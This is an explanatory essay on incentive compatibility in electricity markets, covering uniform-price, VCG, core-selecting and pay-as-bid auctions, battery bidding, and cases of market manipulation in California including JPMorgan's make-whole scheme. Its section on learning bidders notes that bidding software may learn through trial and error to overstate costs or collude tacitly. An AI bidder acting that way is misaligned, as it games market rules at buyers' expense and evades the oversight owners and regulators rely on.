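# Incentive compatibility in electricity markets with autonomous AI bidders

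## How an electricity market turns bids into prices and dispatch

A wholesale electricity market is a repeated auction. Power plants, batteries and large buyers submit bids stating the prices and quantities at which they will sell or buy. A central program then works out which plants should run and what price applies. A market rule is incentive compatible if sellers do best by bidding their true costs and buyers do best by bidding the true value of the power to them. Under such a rule, the auction can find the cheapest way to meet demand, because nobody gains by overstating a cost.

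Software now writes many of these bids. Participants in Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) revised their bids 5.4 million times in 2020 and 73 million times in 2025, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's (AER) *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). The AER attributes the growth mainly to batteries and automated bidding.

Letting algorithms choose bids raises two questions. The first is whether bids stay close to true costs, since buyers overpay if they do not. The second is whether the resulting behaviour keeps the grid reliable. Accurate bids would not guarantee reliability, because a thousand batteries could each bid their exact cost and still all switch from charging to discharging in the same second in response to the same price.

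### Keeping supply equal to demand

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. A mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Australia. The frequency drops when a large power plant fails and rises when a big factory shuts down. The US federal energy regulator, FERC (2020), attributes departures from 60 hertz to such imbalances. Small departures are routine, but a large one can make power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which removes more supply. NERC (2019), the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, warns that widespread blackouts can follow.

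The system operator is responsible for preventing this. It forecasts demand, tells each plant how much to generate (an instruction known as dispatch) and usually runs the real-time market. Six operators under FERC's oversight manage transmission for 190 million people in the United States, according to FERC's *RTO in America*. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) does the same work in the NEM.

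Most US operators run two linked energy markets. In the day-ahead market, plants offer power for each hour of the next day, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets its forecast. Big plants need this notice to start up and arrange fuel. FERC explains that the result is a financial commitment. The real-time market then settles any difference from it. Suppose a plant sells 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) for one hour at a day-ahead price of $30 per MWh, but a fault limits it to 40 MWh. If the real-time price is $45, the plant keeps its $1,500 from the day-ahead sale but pays $450 for the missing 10 MWh. The NEM has no binding day-ahead auction. Participants submit bids the day before, but only the real-time auction sets the price. Many generators and retailers sign separate contracts to protect themselves from price swings.

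Neither kind of energy market can balance supply and demand in the seconds after a plant fails, so operators also buy reserves in ancillary service markets, paying plants and batteries to stand ready to change output quickly. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes the Australian version, in which "raise" services add power or cut consumption when frequency is too low, and "lower" services do the reverse. Reserves and energy use the same equipment. For example, a battery that can discharge at 50 megawatts (MW) and has promised 20 MW of raise reserve can sell at most 30 MW of energy. A bid in one market therefore depends on prices in the other.

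Some regions also have a capacity market, which pays plants for being available in future years. The NEM has no capacity market, so its plants must cover their costs mostly from energy sales and contracts tied to energy prices.

### One price for every accepted seller

In a simple example, three generators, A, B and C, have 50 MW of capacity each. Running costs are $20 per MWh for A, $30 for B and $80 for C. Demand is 80 MW, and the operator can treat it as fixed because it hardly reacts to price in the short run. Each generator bids its true cost.

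The operator ranks the bids from lowest to highest price and accepts them until it has 80 MW. A runs at its full 50 MW, B supplies the other 30 MW, and C stays off. B's $30 bid is the last one needed, so it sets the clearing price. This is a uniform-price auction, in which every accepted seller receives the same clearing price regardless of its own bid.

| Generator | True cost and bid ($/MWh) | Output (MW) | Revenue in one hour | Running cost | Margin |
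|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| B | 30 | 30 | $900 | $900 | $0 |
| C | 80 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Meeting demand costs $1,900 in fuel and other running expenses, the least possible with these plants. Buyers pay $2,400. The $500 difference goes to A, which has to cover its construction costs from such margins. If demand rises to 110 MW, C must supply the last 10 MW and the price rises to $80. A's hourly margin is then $3,000 and B's is $2,500, although neither plant's costs have changed. One justification FERC offers for paying cheap plants more than they bid is that the margin encourages investors to build more of them, which could lower prices in the long run. FERC adds that not everyone accepts this in all circumstances.

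The uniform price also gives sellers a reason to bid their true costs. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the NEM's rules, sets out the argument in staff research titled *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. If A bids $25 instead of its cost of $20, the price is still $30 and A earns the same. But on a windy day the price might be $22, and the $25 bid would leave A idle when it could have made $2 on every MWh. If A bids below $20, it might have to run at a loss.

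That reasoning holds only if A has no influence on the price. The AEMC staff state a related condition, that a generator can neither predict its rivals' bids nor collude to set them. The reasoning does not apply to B, because B's own bid sets the price. Market power is the ability to move the price profitably by changing one's own bid. A common way to use it is withholding, which means keeping capacity out of dispatch, either by not offering it or by pricing it too high for the operator to accept.

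### When a transmission line is full

So far the example has ignored where the three generators are. Suppose A and B are in the countryside, C and all 80 MW of demand are in a city, and one transmission line connects the two places. As long as the line can carry 80 MW, dispatch and prices stay the same.

Suppose heat or a fault cuts the line's limit to 60 MW. A still sends 50 MW, but B can send only 10 MW, so C has to start up to supply the remaining 20 MW. One more MWh in the countryside would come from B and cost $30, while one more in the city would have to come from C and cost $80. These are locational marginal prices, the cost of supplying one more MWh at a given point on the network. In practice, such prices also include the energy that power lines lose as heat, as FERC explains, but large differences between them come from full lines.

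Before the line filled up, C's bid did not matter, because B had 20 MW to spare at $30. Now no other plant can serve the last 20 MW in the city, so the operator would need C even if it bid $500 or $5,000. A limit on a line some distance away has given C market power without any change in the plant's size or technology, and that power will disappear when the limit lifts. A measure of competition averaged over a whole country and year can easily miss this.

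The NEM prices location more coarsely than many US markets, with one price for each of its five regions. Lines called interconnectors join the regions. The AER finds that imports over these lines restrain large local generators only when the lines have spare capacity. It judges that competition improved on average in 2025 but that risks remain at particular times and places, especially in the evening, when solar output is low.

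A full line also leaves the operator with a surplus. In the example, city buyers pay $80 for each of the 60 MWh delivered over the line in an hour, while A and B receive $30, so the surplus is $3,000 an hour. AEMO auctions the rights to such surpluses in advance, mostly to companies hedging against a split in prices. But a company that owns both these rights and a power plant may profit from the split itself, so the AER considers those rights when it judges how a generator has bid.

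### How bidding works in the NEM

The NEM clears every five minutes, with around 420 generating units and batteries taking part. Prices can range from −$1,000 per MWh, at which a plant pays to keep generating, to a cap that the AEMC lists as $23,200 from July 2026. Because this range is so wide, a few intervals can largely determine a plant's earnings for the month.

Each participant chooses up to ten price bands for a unit and states how many megawatts it offers in each band for every five-minute interval. AEMO's *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025) sets the deadline for these offers at 12:30 pm on the day before. After that, participants cannot change the price bands, but they can rebid the quantities until just before dispatch.

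This weakens the price lock. Suppose B's owner has included $30 and $300 among its ten price bands and offered all 50 MW at $30. At 5 pm, the owner moves 20 MW to the $300 band. The bid's prices haven't changed, but 20 MW of B's capacity is now offered at ten times the price. The owner may have a sound reason, such as a failing pump that makes full output risky. It may also have noticed that the market is short of supply. Because a very late change leaves rivals no time to respond, the rules require participants to rebid as soon as practicable after conditions change. Participants must also give a brief, specific and verifiable reason.

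Participants use a good deal of public information when they rebid. Every five minutes, AEMO publishes a new price forecast for at least the next hour, and at the start of the next trading day it releases all submitted bids.

### Autobidders and learning bidders

An autobidder is software that computes and submits bids for a plant or battery. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) describes an algorithm that follows pre-defined instructions and decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of a bid with little or no human involvement. The regulator says such systems make the vast majority of rebids for batteries and renewable plants. Batteries alone submitted 49 million rebids in 2025, up from 2.6 million in 2020. The average unit across all technologies submitted about 189,000 bids in 2025, or roughly one every three minutes.

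Batteries need the software because their true cost keeps changing. Unlike a coal plant's cost, which depends mostly on fuel, a battery's depends on what its stored energy could earn later. Suppose a battery charged at midday for $10 per MWh, and its operator expects a price of $200 at seven in the evening. If the market offers $90 at five o'clock, selling would bring in $80 more than the energy cost, but it would use up energy that could fetch $200 two hours later. Leaving aside losses and wear, the battery's true cost at five o'clock is therefore $200, and that is its honest bid. If the evening forecast then drops to $70, so does the honest bid. The software has to repeat this calculation as forecasts change, track the state of charge (the energy left in the battery), fill ten bands for charging and ten for discharging, and weigh energy sales against reserves.

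This makes it hard to judge whether bids are truthful. Eschenbaum counts battery capacity priced above the clearing price as withheld from dispatch in that interval, but the bidder may sensibly be saving the energy to sell later. Distinguishing such a plan from an untruthful bid requires knowing the battery's opportunity cost, which is a forecast inside the bidder's software. When the AER examined battery bids in New South Wales, it did not compare them with estimated costs, because charging and opportunity costs can change too quickly.

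Owners still set an autobidder's limits, including how much risk to take and how much battery wear to accept. But Eschenbaum thinks owners probably rarely override individual bids, because the calculations are so complicated. Many buy the software from a provider that may also supply their competitors.

An autobidder can follow a fixed rule written by its designer instead of learning how to bid. An engineer who reads the rule can predict what it will do on its own, though perhaps not how it will interact with other bidders. AEMC staff give the example of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 whose programs each followed a simple pricing rule. One set its price at 1.27 times the competition's average, and the other at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. With no other sellers, each round of updates multiplied the price by nearly 1.27, and the price of a biology textbook reached $23 million.

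A learning bidder is an autobidder whose strategy comes at least partly from feedback on past results. It tries a bid, records the profit, and becomes more likely to repeat bids that were profitable. Software that uses machine learning only to forecast prices, and then applies a fixed method to turn the forecast into bids, is not a learning bidder. The difference matters for incentive compatibility because a learning bidder may come to overstate its costs through trial and error if doing so is profitable, even if nobody instructs it to.

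Trial and error may also lead several bidders to tacit collusion, which is coordination on higher prices without any agreement or communication. Each seller avoids undercutting the others because it expects that doing so would soon cost it more than it gained. People can do this too, and the AEMC staff argue that it is easier where sellers offer an identical product, compete often (105,120 times a year in the NEM) and can see what their rivals do.

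## Why bidding true cost is often not the best strategy

The three generators in the earlier example have 50 MW each and running costs of $20 (A), $30 (B) and $80 (C) per MWh, and demand is 80 MW. When all three bid their costs, B's bid sets the price at $30 and B earns no margin. If B's owner raises its bid to just under $80, the operator still takes 50 MW from A and 30 MW from B, because C is still more expensive, but the clearing price rises to almost $80. B's margin rises from zero to about $1,500 an hour, and buyers pay about $6,400 an hour instead of $2,400.

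B's owner can get nearly the same result by withholding capacity. If the owner offers only 29 MW, at the true cost of $30, C has to supply the last megawatt and the price rises to $80. B then makes a profit of $50 on each of 29 MWh, or $1,450.

A uniform-price auction is not incentive compatible for a large seller, because a higher bid on its last unit raises the price of all the others. Ausubel et al. (2014) note that the incentive to bid truthfully does not extend to uniform-price auctions in which bidders want several units. *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction*, a study of the daily power auction in England and Wales, found evidence that generators raised their bids for this reason.

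A's owner could also raise the price. If A bids just under $80 while B bids $30, B sells 50 MW and A sells 30 MW, which earns A $1,800 instead of $500. But A would prefer that B raise the price, because A would then sell all 50 MW at almost $80 and earn $3,000. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither owner can gain by changing its bid alone. Buyers pay the same in both, but when A is the high bidder, B's more expensive power replaces 20 MW of A's and running costs rise from $1,900 to $2,100.

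### How large a markup pays

A seller's residual demand is what remains for it at each price after its rivals have sold all they are willing to sell at that price. Suppose a seller is supplying q MWh at price p, and its marginal cost (the cost of one more MWh) is c. If it pushes the price up by $1, it gains $1 on each of the q units. It also loses b units to rivals, where b is the slope of residual demand, and each of those units was earning p − c. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

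p − c = q / b

A seller of 300 MWh that loses 10 MWh of sales for each dollar it adds to its price should set that price $30 above its marginal cost. If it would lose 100 MWh per dollar, the best markup is $3. *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity markets* (Holmberg and Newbery, 2024) states this condition as a share of the price. The markup divided by the price equals one over the elasticity of residual demand, which is the percentage of sales the seller loses when it raises its price by 1%.

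B's residual demand is 30 MW at every price between $20 and $80, because A has no more to offer and C won't run for less than $80. The slope is zero, so B can raise its price up to C's bid without losing sales. If C were out for repairs, B would be a pivotal supplier, meaning that demand could not be met without its capacity, and only the market's price cap would limit its markup.

Forward contracts weaken the incentive to bid above cost. If a seller has already sold x MWh at a fixed price, a higher market price doesn't raise its revenue from those units, and the condition becomes p − c = (q − x) / b. If B had sold 30 MWh in advance, it would have had no reason to bid above $30. A firm that has contracted to deliver more than it generates is a net buyer and gains from pushing the price down. Holmberg and Newbery calculate that when firms sell half their output forward, the efficiency loss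 from market power, relative to profits, shrinks by a factor of 4 to 10.

### Choosing a whole schedule when demand is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the seller knows its residual demand. In practice, the seller submits a schedule of prices and quantities before it knows demand, which depends partly on how hot the evening is. *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Klemperer and Meyer, 1989) analyses competition between firms that choose such schedules, called supply functions. In a supply function equilibrium, no firm can raise its expected profit by changing its own schedule while the others keep theirs.

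If everyone knew demand in advance, only one point on each schedule would matter to the firm submitting it. The firm could choose any shape for the rest, and that shape would determine how much rivals would lose by raising the price. Klemperer and Meyer found that this allows an enormous number of equilibria. Uncertainty about demand rules out most of them, because any point on the schedule might set the price, so every point has to satisfy the markup condition for its own level of demand.

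The case of n identical firms with constant marginal cost c, facing demand that does not react to price, is simple enough to solve. Let S(p) be each firm's schedule. When the price rises by $1, the n − 1 rivals together supply (n − 1)S′(p) more, and this is the slope b. The condition is then

p − c = S(p) / [(n − 1) S′(p)]

If the price reaches the cap P just as every firm reaches its capacity k, the solution is

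p − c = (P − c) × (q / k)ⁿ⁻¹

With a marginal cost of $30 and a cap of $1,030, the markups are as follows.

| Number of equal firms | Markup when demand is 50% of capacity | Markup when demand is 90% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | $900 |
| 5 | $63 | $656 |
| 10 | $2 | $387 |
| 20 | less than 1 cent | $135 |

Adding competitors brings bids much closer to true cost when there is spare capacity, but has much less effect when capacity is scarce. Holmberg and Newbery call this pattern hockey-stick bidding, after the shape of the price curve, and cite evidence of it from Texas.

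Power companies do not all bid as the theory prescribes. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) studies the Texas balancing market, a uniform-price auction that handled roughly 2–5% of the state's electricity. It uses data on bids and marginal costs from September 2001 to January 2003 to compute the bid schedule that would have maximised each firm's profit. The largest firms' bids were close to this schedule. Small firms submitted schedules that were too steep, so the operator rarely called on them even when running would have been profitable. These steep bids caused more waste than the large firms' deliberate markups.

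Hortaçsu and Puller attribute the difference to the fixed cost of a sophisticated trading operation, which a small firm cannot spread over many sales. Bidding software lowers that cost, so it may put idle plants to use and help medium-sized firms find markups they would otherwise miss.

### A payment rule that rewards the truth

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism keeps the same dispatch but changes what sellers receive. The operator first finds the cheapest way to meet demand. For each seller, it then calculates what meeting demand would have cost without that seller, subtracts the bid cost of the power the other sellers actually supply, and pays the seller the difference.

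| Generator | Cost of meeting demand without it | Bid cost of the others' output | VCG payment | Payment per MWh | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,900 | $900 | $3,000 | $60 | $2,000 |
| B | $3,400 | $1,000 | $2,400 | $80 | $1,500 |
| C | $1,900 | $1,900 | $0 | – | $0 |

B's bid does not appear in its payment and affects only how much B runs. B's profit is $3,400 minus the total cost of meeting demand, with B counted at its true cost. B's owner therefore wants the operator to minimize that total, which the operator will do if B bids its true cost.

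B cannot earn more by bidding anything other than its true cost. If it bids $79, the dispatch and its payment are the same as with a truthful bid. If it bids $90, C takes its place and B loses its $1,500 margin. If it bids $10, it displaces 20 MW of A's cheaper power. Its payment rises to $2,800 and its running cost to $1,500, so its margin falls to $1,300. By the same reasoning, bidding true cost is B's best choice whatever A and C bid, which makes it a dominant strategy.

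Buyers pay $5,400 under VCG. They would pay only $2,400 under uniform pricing if B bid truthfully, but B has no reason to, and they pay about $6,400 when it bids just under $80. B's margin is about $1,500 both under VCG and when it overbids under uniform pricing. In effect, VCG gives B the profit it could have made by overstating its cost, so B no longer needs to overstate it.

### Why power markets do not use VCG

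One obstacle is that the payments can exceed what the operator collects. If buyers in the example paid $30 per MWh, the cost of the next unit, the operator would collect $2,400 and owe $5,400. It could charge buyers more, but where buyers also submit bids, a higher charge gives them a reason to understate what power is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no exchange can always be efficient, truthful, voluntary and self-financing. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, computed payments for a two-sided test market with four bidders. Locational marginal prices left the operator with a surplus of $2.80, while VCG left it $34.80 short.

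VCG also pays different prices for identical power. In this example, A gets $60 per MWh and B gets $80. Karaca and Kamgarpour say that bidders may find this hard to accept and that the law may forbid it.

VCG's most serious weakness in a market that repeats every day is that bidding true cost is the best strategy only for a bidder acting alone. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an operator needs 800 MW. Two bidders can each supply 400 MW, at true costs of $100 and $400. A third offers 800 MW as a block for $600. If everyone bids their true cost, the first two win and VCG pays them $200 and $500. If those two agree to bid zero, each receives $600, because the operator would have to buy the $600 block if either one were missing.

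A single company can do this under two names. Suppose its true cost for 800 MW is $700, so it should lose to the $600 block. It registers as two bidders, offers 400 MW at $0 under each name, and collects $1,200.

Karaca and colleagues prove that VCG resists such schemes exactly when sellers are substitutes, meaning that the more sellers the operator already has, the less it saves by adding another. The two 400 MW bidders violate this condition because neither can displace the block without the other. Sellers are substitutes if costs are convex (each extra MWh costs at least as much as the one before) and the constraints are simple, as with A, B and C. Start-up costs and transmission limits generally violate these requirements.

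Even with A, B and C, the protection is only against losing bidders who collude and sellers who bid under several names. If B raises its bid to just under $80 under VCG, its own payment stays at $2,400, but A's rises from $3,000 to almost $4,000, so an owner of both plants would profit from raising B's bid. Karaca and Kamgarpour acknowledge that no payment rule can stop all sellers from inflating their bids together.

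### Core-selecting auctions as a compromise

In the 800 MW example, honest bidders receive $700 although the operator has an offer to supply everything for $600. A core-selecting auction prevents this. Payments are in the core if, based on the submitted bids, no subset of the sellers could make a separate deal with the operator that would leave both the operator and all of those sellers better off. The two 400 MW bidders can then receive at most $600 in total.

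Many sets of payments meet that test. Karaca and Kamgarpour propose choosing the sets that give sellers the most in total and, among those, the one closest to VCG. The two bidders then receive $150 and $450. The company with two names would receive at most $600 for power that costs it $700, so its scheme would no longer be profitable.

Paying sellers as much as the core allows keeps their incentive to lie small. Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that the most a seller can gain by misstating its cost when acting alone is its VCG margin minus the margin it would get by bidding honestly under the rule in force. Each of the two bidders could gain up to $50. When the VCG payments already lie in the core, the proposed rule gives the same payments as VCG, and no seller can gain by lying alone. This holds for A, B and C, so their bill remains $5,400.

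Locational marginal prices, where they exist, are also in the core, so current markets already resist manipulation by losing bidders and by sellers bidding under several names. The proposal reduces the incentive to overstate costs, and its payments still make sense when start-up costs mean that no single price can support the cheapest dispatch. Operators now handle that problem with make-whole payments, which cover a generator's costs when market revenue does not, but bidders can exploit these payments too.

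Karaca and Kamgarpour applied the core-selecting rule to the bids from one week of the Swiss reserve auction in 2014. Total payments would have been 2.293 million francs under pay-as-bid, 2.437 million under the core-selecting rule and 2.529 million under VCG. We can't tell from these figures which rule would be cheapest in use, because the bids came from a pay-as-bid auction and presumably included markups that sellers would drop under a more truthful rule. The core-selecting calculation took about 11 minutes on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for a weekly auction but more than twice as long as an Australian dispatch interval. Regulators have used related designs to sell radio spectrum in the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

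### Whether a large market is enough

If truthful payment rules are impractical, competition may make bids nearly truthful without them. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) distinguish rules that participants can game in a market of any size from rules that become hard to game as the market grows. Under the second kind of rule, a participant who knows roughly how others tend to bid, but not their exact bids, loses almost nothing by bidding truthfully in a large enough market. Uniform pricing is a rule of this kind because a small seller almost never sets the price.

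*Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for sellers who submit whole supply schedules. As the number of sellers grows, each increasingly treats the price as outside its control. The gap between bid and cost is inversely proportional to the number of sellers, and the efficiency loss shrinks even faster.

Holmberg and Newbery find that 5 to 10 identical firms without contracts are enough to keep the efficiency loss below 1% of profits on average. But efficiency loss is a poor guide to what buyers pay. When B bids just under $80, the same plants run and demand does not change, so the efficiency loss is zero, but buyers pay $4,000 more an hour.

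Large-market results also hold only if every participant is small. In *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder*, Baisa and Burkett model one big buyer among infinitely many tiny ones and find that any serious bid by the big buyer still determines the clearing price. Adding small solar farms to a market would not by itself change the incentives of a company that owns a fifth of the flexible plants.

Extra sellers also don't help where a full transmission line keeps their power out. If the line into the city is full, a hundred more generators in the countryside would not change C's residual demand. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2023) cites theoretical work in which colluding firms deliberately congest lines to create a small market they can control. Scarcity has a similar effect across a whole region. Rivals already running at full capacity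 cannot produce more when the price rises, so b falls towards zero and the profitable markup grows. In the table, ten equal firms add $2 to the price at half load and $387 at 90%. Bids can therefore be close to true cost in most hours of the year but far above it in the hours when prices matter most.

### Paying each seller its own bid

A pay-as-bid auction pays each seller only what it asked for, so B's bid would no longer raise the price for everyone. But A would make no profit by bidding its $20 cost, so its owner has to guess the highest bid the operator will accept and bid just below it. If the owners of A and B both expect C's $80 to be the limit, they both bid just under $80 and buyers again pay about $6,400. If A's owner guesses too high, a more expensive plant runs in A's place. Sellers still have to guess in a larger market, so pay-as-bid fails Azevedo and Budish's test.

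Holmberg and Newbery report that, in theory, buyers should pay less in a single pay-as-bid auction if costs are common knowledge, but that laboratory experiments have contradicted this. Great Britain switched its balancing market to pay-as-bid in 2001 and wholesale prices fell, but they cite research that attributes the fall to new capacity and to large firms selling plants. Pay-as-bid also makes bidding more complicated, which is hardest on small firms and may discourage new ones from entering.

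*Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) models two identical firms that meet in the same auction indefinitely. Under uniform pricing, they can bid very differently so that neither is tempted to undercut the other. One bids the high price and sells whatever demand is left over. The other bids close to zero and sells its full capacity at the high price, so it gains nothing by changing its bid. The high bidder could sell more only by undercutting the bid near zero, which would push the price close to zero. The firms take turns in the two roles so that both are willing to continue.

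Under pay-as-bid, the low bidder would receive its own low price, so this arrangement would not work. Both firms have to bid high, and each can then take the other's sales by bidding slightly less. Fabra concludes that uniform pricing can sustain collusive profits at least as high as under pay-as-bid, and strictly higher ones when capacity is not too large relative to demand and the firms are not too patient. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* extends the analysis to firms that also choose how much to offer, and finds cases in which only uniform pricing can sustain the full monopoly outcome. Brown and colleagues note that a later paper disputes Fabra's conclusion for cases where demand is uncertain.

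The AEMC staff research takes the opposite view, that uniform pricing reduces the risk of collusion. It cites a 1962 argument about US Treasury bill auctions that bidders whose price is their own bid need to know what others will bid, and so have more reason to collude. *Do Pay-As-Bid Auctions Favor Collusion?* (Heim and Götz, 2021) adds evidence from Germany's market for reserve power. A dominant supplier in a pay-as-bid auction can say that a very high bid was an honest misjudgment of the highest acceptable price, and an authority will struggle to prove otherwise. Heim and Götz suggest that pay-as-bid may even encourage withholding and collusion where market power is high.

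These arguments concern different stages of collusion. The Treasury-bill argument is about the motive to share information, Fabra's is about whether firms will stick to high prices, and Heim and Götz's is about whether anyone can catch them. Fabra's mechanism is more relevant than the Treasury-bill argument to software that adjusts its bids without communicating, because it needs no exchange of information beyond the prices the market announces. That is a reason to worry about uniform pricing but hardly a reason to abandon it, since pay-as-bid pricing makes collusion harder to detect.

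### The true cost of stored energy

Every test of truthfulness so far compares a bid with a known cost. A battery's cost depends on what its energy could earn later. Let Vₜ(s, x) be the most profit the battery can expect from interval t onwards if it holds s MWh and x is everything its software knows, including the current price p and its forecasts. If u is the energy it buys, d the energy it sells, η the share of purchased energy that survives storage, and w the cost of wear per MWh sold, then

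Vₜ(s, x) = max { p(d − u) − wd + E[Vₜ₊₁(s + ηu − d, x′)] }

The software chooses u and d within the battery's limits on power and storage. E is the expected value given x, and x′ is the information the software will have in the next interval. Because the value of energy in each interval depends on its value in the next, the software solves the equation backwards from the end of the planning period. For a battery too small to affect prices, the honest bid to sell one more MWh is w plus the resulting drop in expected future value.

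Suppose a battery holds 1 MWh that it can sell at five, six or seven o'clock, with no wear and no chance to recharge. At seven the price will be $300 or $60 with equal probability, so waiting until then is worth $180. At six the price will be $250 or $100, also with equal probability. The bidder will sell at $250 but wait if the price is $100, so before the six o'clock price is known, the energy is worth (250 + 180) / 2, or $215. The honest bid at five is therefore $215, which is higher than the average price at six ($175) or seven ($180) because the bidder can see the six o'clock price before deciding whether to wait.

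If the software instead estimated a 70% chance of a $300 price at seven o'clock, the honest bid at five would be $239. Nobody can tell from one evening's prices whether 50% or 70% was the right estimate, so an owner who wanted to overstate its cost could use the higher one.

For a battery large enough to move the price, the meaning of true cost becomes unclear. Suppose its owner plans to sell 50 MWh at 7 p.m. for $200 per MWh, and each additional MWh would lower the price by $1. Selling 51 MWh at $199 brings in only $149 more, so the owner would rather sell the extra unit at 5 p.m. for anything above $149. For the grid, that unit is still worth about $200 at 7 p.m., because it would replace power costing that much. The owner therefore exercises market power by bidding too low early in the evening, which leads to a shortage later. Batteries in Australia do influence prices. Eschenbaum estimates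 their opportunity costs with an equation of this type and recalculates prices under alternative bids. The change of bid that would most benefit a single battery's owner typically moves the regional price by $1.28 per MWh, and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases.

Owners of hydroelectric reservoirs have always had to make the same calculation for stored water. Holmberg and Newbery (2010), in *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions*, suggest that regulators infer such costs from bids instead of estimating them directly. A regulator with everyone's bids can measure a seller's residual demand, compute the markup q / b and subtract it from the price to get the cost. The method assumes that the seller maximised its own profit and forecast its residual demand well. If the seller was coordinating with rivals, the inferred cost would include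 part of the collusive markup. A cap on storage bids would also need a cost estimate, and a cap set too low could force a battery to sell its energy before the evening peak.

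## How bidders have exploited market rules

Overstating costs is the simplest way to profit from a uniform-price auction. But besides paying the clearing price for energy, electricity markets pay for services such as keeping a plant running, cutting consumption or balancing the grid at short notice. Each payment has its own formula, and bidders have exploited these formulas too.

### Withholding in California

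California's restructured market began in 1998. About 85% of sales went through the Power Exchange, a day-ahead auction with a single clearing price for each hour, and the system operator ran a smaller real-time market. The two largest utilities had sold most of their fossil-fuel plants to other companies, so no seller looked dominant. Most customers paid frozen retail rates, which gave them no reason to use less when wholesale prices rose.

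An owner of several plants can profit by withholding one of them, because this raises the price the others earn. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, point out that even a firm with a very small market share can profit this way when demand does not react to price and capacity is short. Regulators in the 1990s mostly judged competition by market shares, which are a poor guide to this risk.

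Wholesale prices rose sharply in the summer of 2000. Fuel and environmental costs were also rising and capacity was scarce, so high prices alone did not prove that anyone had withheld power. To separate the causes, Borenstein and colleagues estimated each generating unit's running cost from technical data gathered when the plants belonged to regulated monopolies. They then calculated what buyers would have paid if every firm had sold power whenever the price exceeded its cost, and compared that with actual spending.

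Their method divides spending into three parts. In the example of generators A, B and C, buyers pay about $6,400 an hour when B bids just under $80. Of that, $1,900 covers the cost of running the plants. Another $500 is competitive rent, the margin A would have earned if everyone had bid their true costs. The remaining $4,000 comes from market power.

Spending on electricity in California rose by $6.94 billion, from $2.04 billion in June to October 1999 to $8.98 billion in the same months of 2000.

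| Source of the increase | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher production costs | 21% | $1.5 billion |
| Higher competitive rents | 20% | $1.4 billion |
| Market power | 59% | $4.1 billion |

Market power was the largest cause of the rise in spending, but not the only one. Borenstein and colleagues find that higher input costs would have tripled spending between the summers of 1998 and 2000 even under perfect competition. Over the same period, the share of spending due to market power rose from 25% to 50%.

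The estimate of market power also includes the effect of anything else that kept prices above the competitive level, such as confusion among generators or faulty dispatch. Borenstein and colleagues argue that no flaw was raising prices all the time, because prices stayed close to cost for long periods. They also made assumptions that tend to understate market power. They did not test for collusion, which later became an issue in Alberta, where firms could study each other's published bids. Collusion is not needed to explain California's prices, because each firm could have gained by withholding supply on its own.

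Under the rate freeze, utilities bought power at soaring prices and resold it at fixed ones. One declared bankruptcy and another threatened to. The Power Exchange closed in January 2001, and the state's Department of Water Resources took over most of the utilities' power purchases.

The crisis also led Congress to give FERC broad powers against manipulation in 2005, after the energy trading company Enron had run several schemes in the California market. FERC left a list of banned practices out of its new rule because it believed no list could anticipate every scheme. A bidder can therefore break FERC's rule while complying with every specific market rule.

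### JPMorgan's bids for make-whole payments

A gas plant cannot run steadily below a minimum output, so a grid operator that wants any of its power has to take at least that much. Without make-whole payments, owners might refuse to start their plants when prices are uncertain.

California's grid operator, CAISO, based these payments on the owner's bid rather than the plant's actual cost. Owners could bid up to twice the estimated cost of running at minimum output. These rules did little harm as long as a high bid made the plant unlikely to run.

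A trading subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan controlled several old gas plants in Southern California. Their running costs were usually above the day-ahead price, which averaged $30 to $35 per MWh. Two units at Huntington Beach rarely ran between January and August 2010, and the subsidiary lost money on them. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how its traders made them profitable from September:

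1. For one unit's first 91 MWh, its minimum output, the traders bid $8,199. That is about $90 per MWh, or twice the estimated cost.
2. For any output above the minimum, they bid −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed. This was an offer to pay CAISO to take the power.
3. CAISO's day-ahead software considered both parts together. If the unit had another 100 MWh to offer, for example, all 191 MWh would have appeared to cost $5,199, or about $27 per MWh. At that price the unit looked cheap, so the software scheduled it to run.
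4. In the real-time market, the traders bid slightly above the going price. CAISO often responded by turning the unit down to its minimum, and JPMorgan bought back the additional power it had sold the day before.

JPMorgan therefore supplied mostly the $90 power and little of the power it had offered at −$30. A flaw in the payment formula made the scheme more profitable. When a unit ran only at its minimum output, one term in the formula fell to zero, so JPMorgan received its full bid price as a make-whole payment and also kept the market revenue for the same power.

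On 22 September 2010, one Huntington Beach unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the $34,605 loss into a $125,382 profit. In the months JPMorgan used the strategy at Huntington Beach, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million after make-whole payments. These figures exclude the rent JPMorgan paid for the plants. In an internal spreadsheet, JPMorgan projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent, if the strategy worked at all its California plants.

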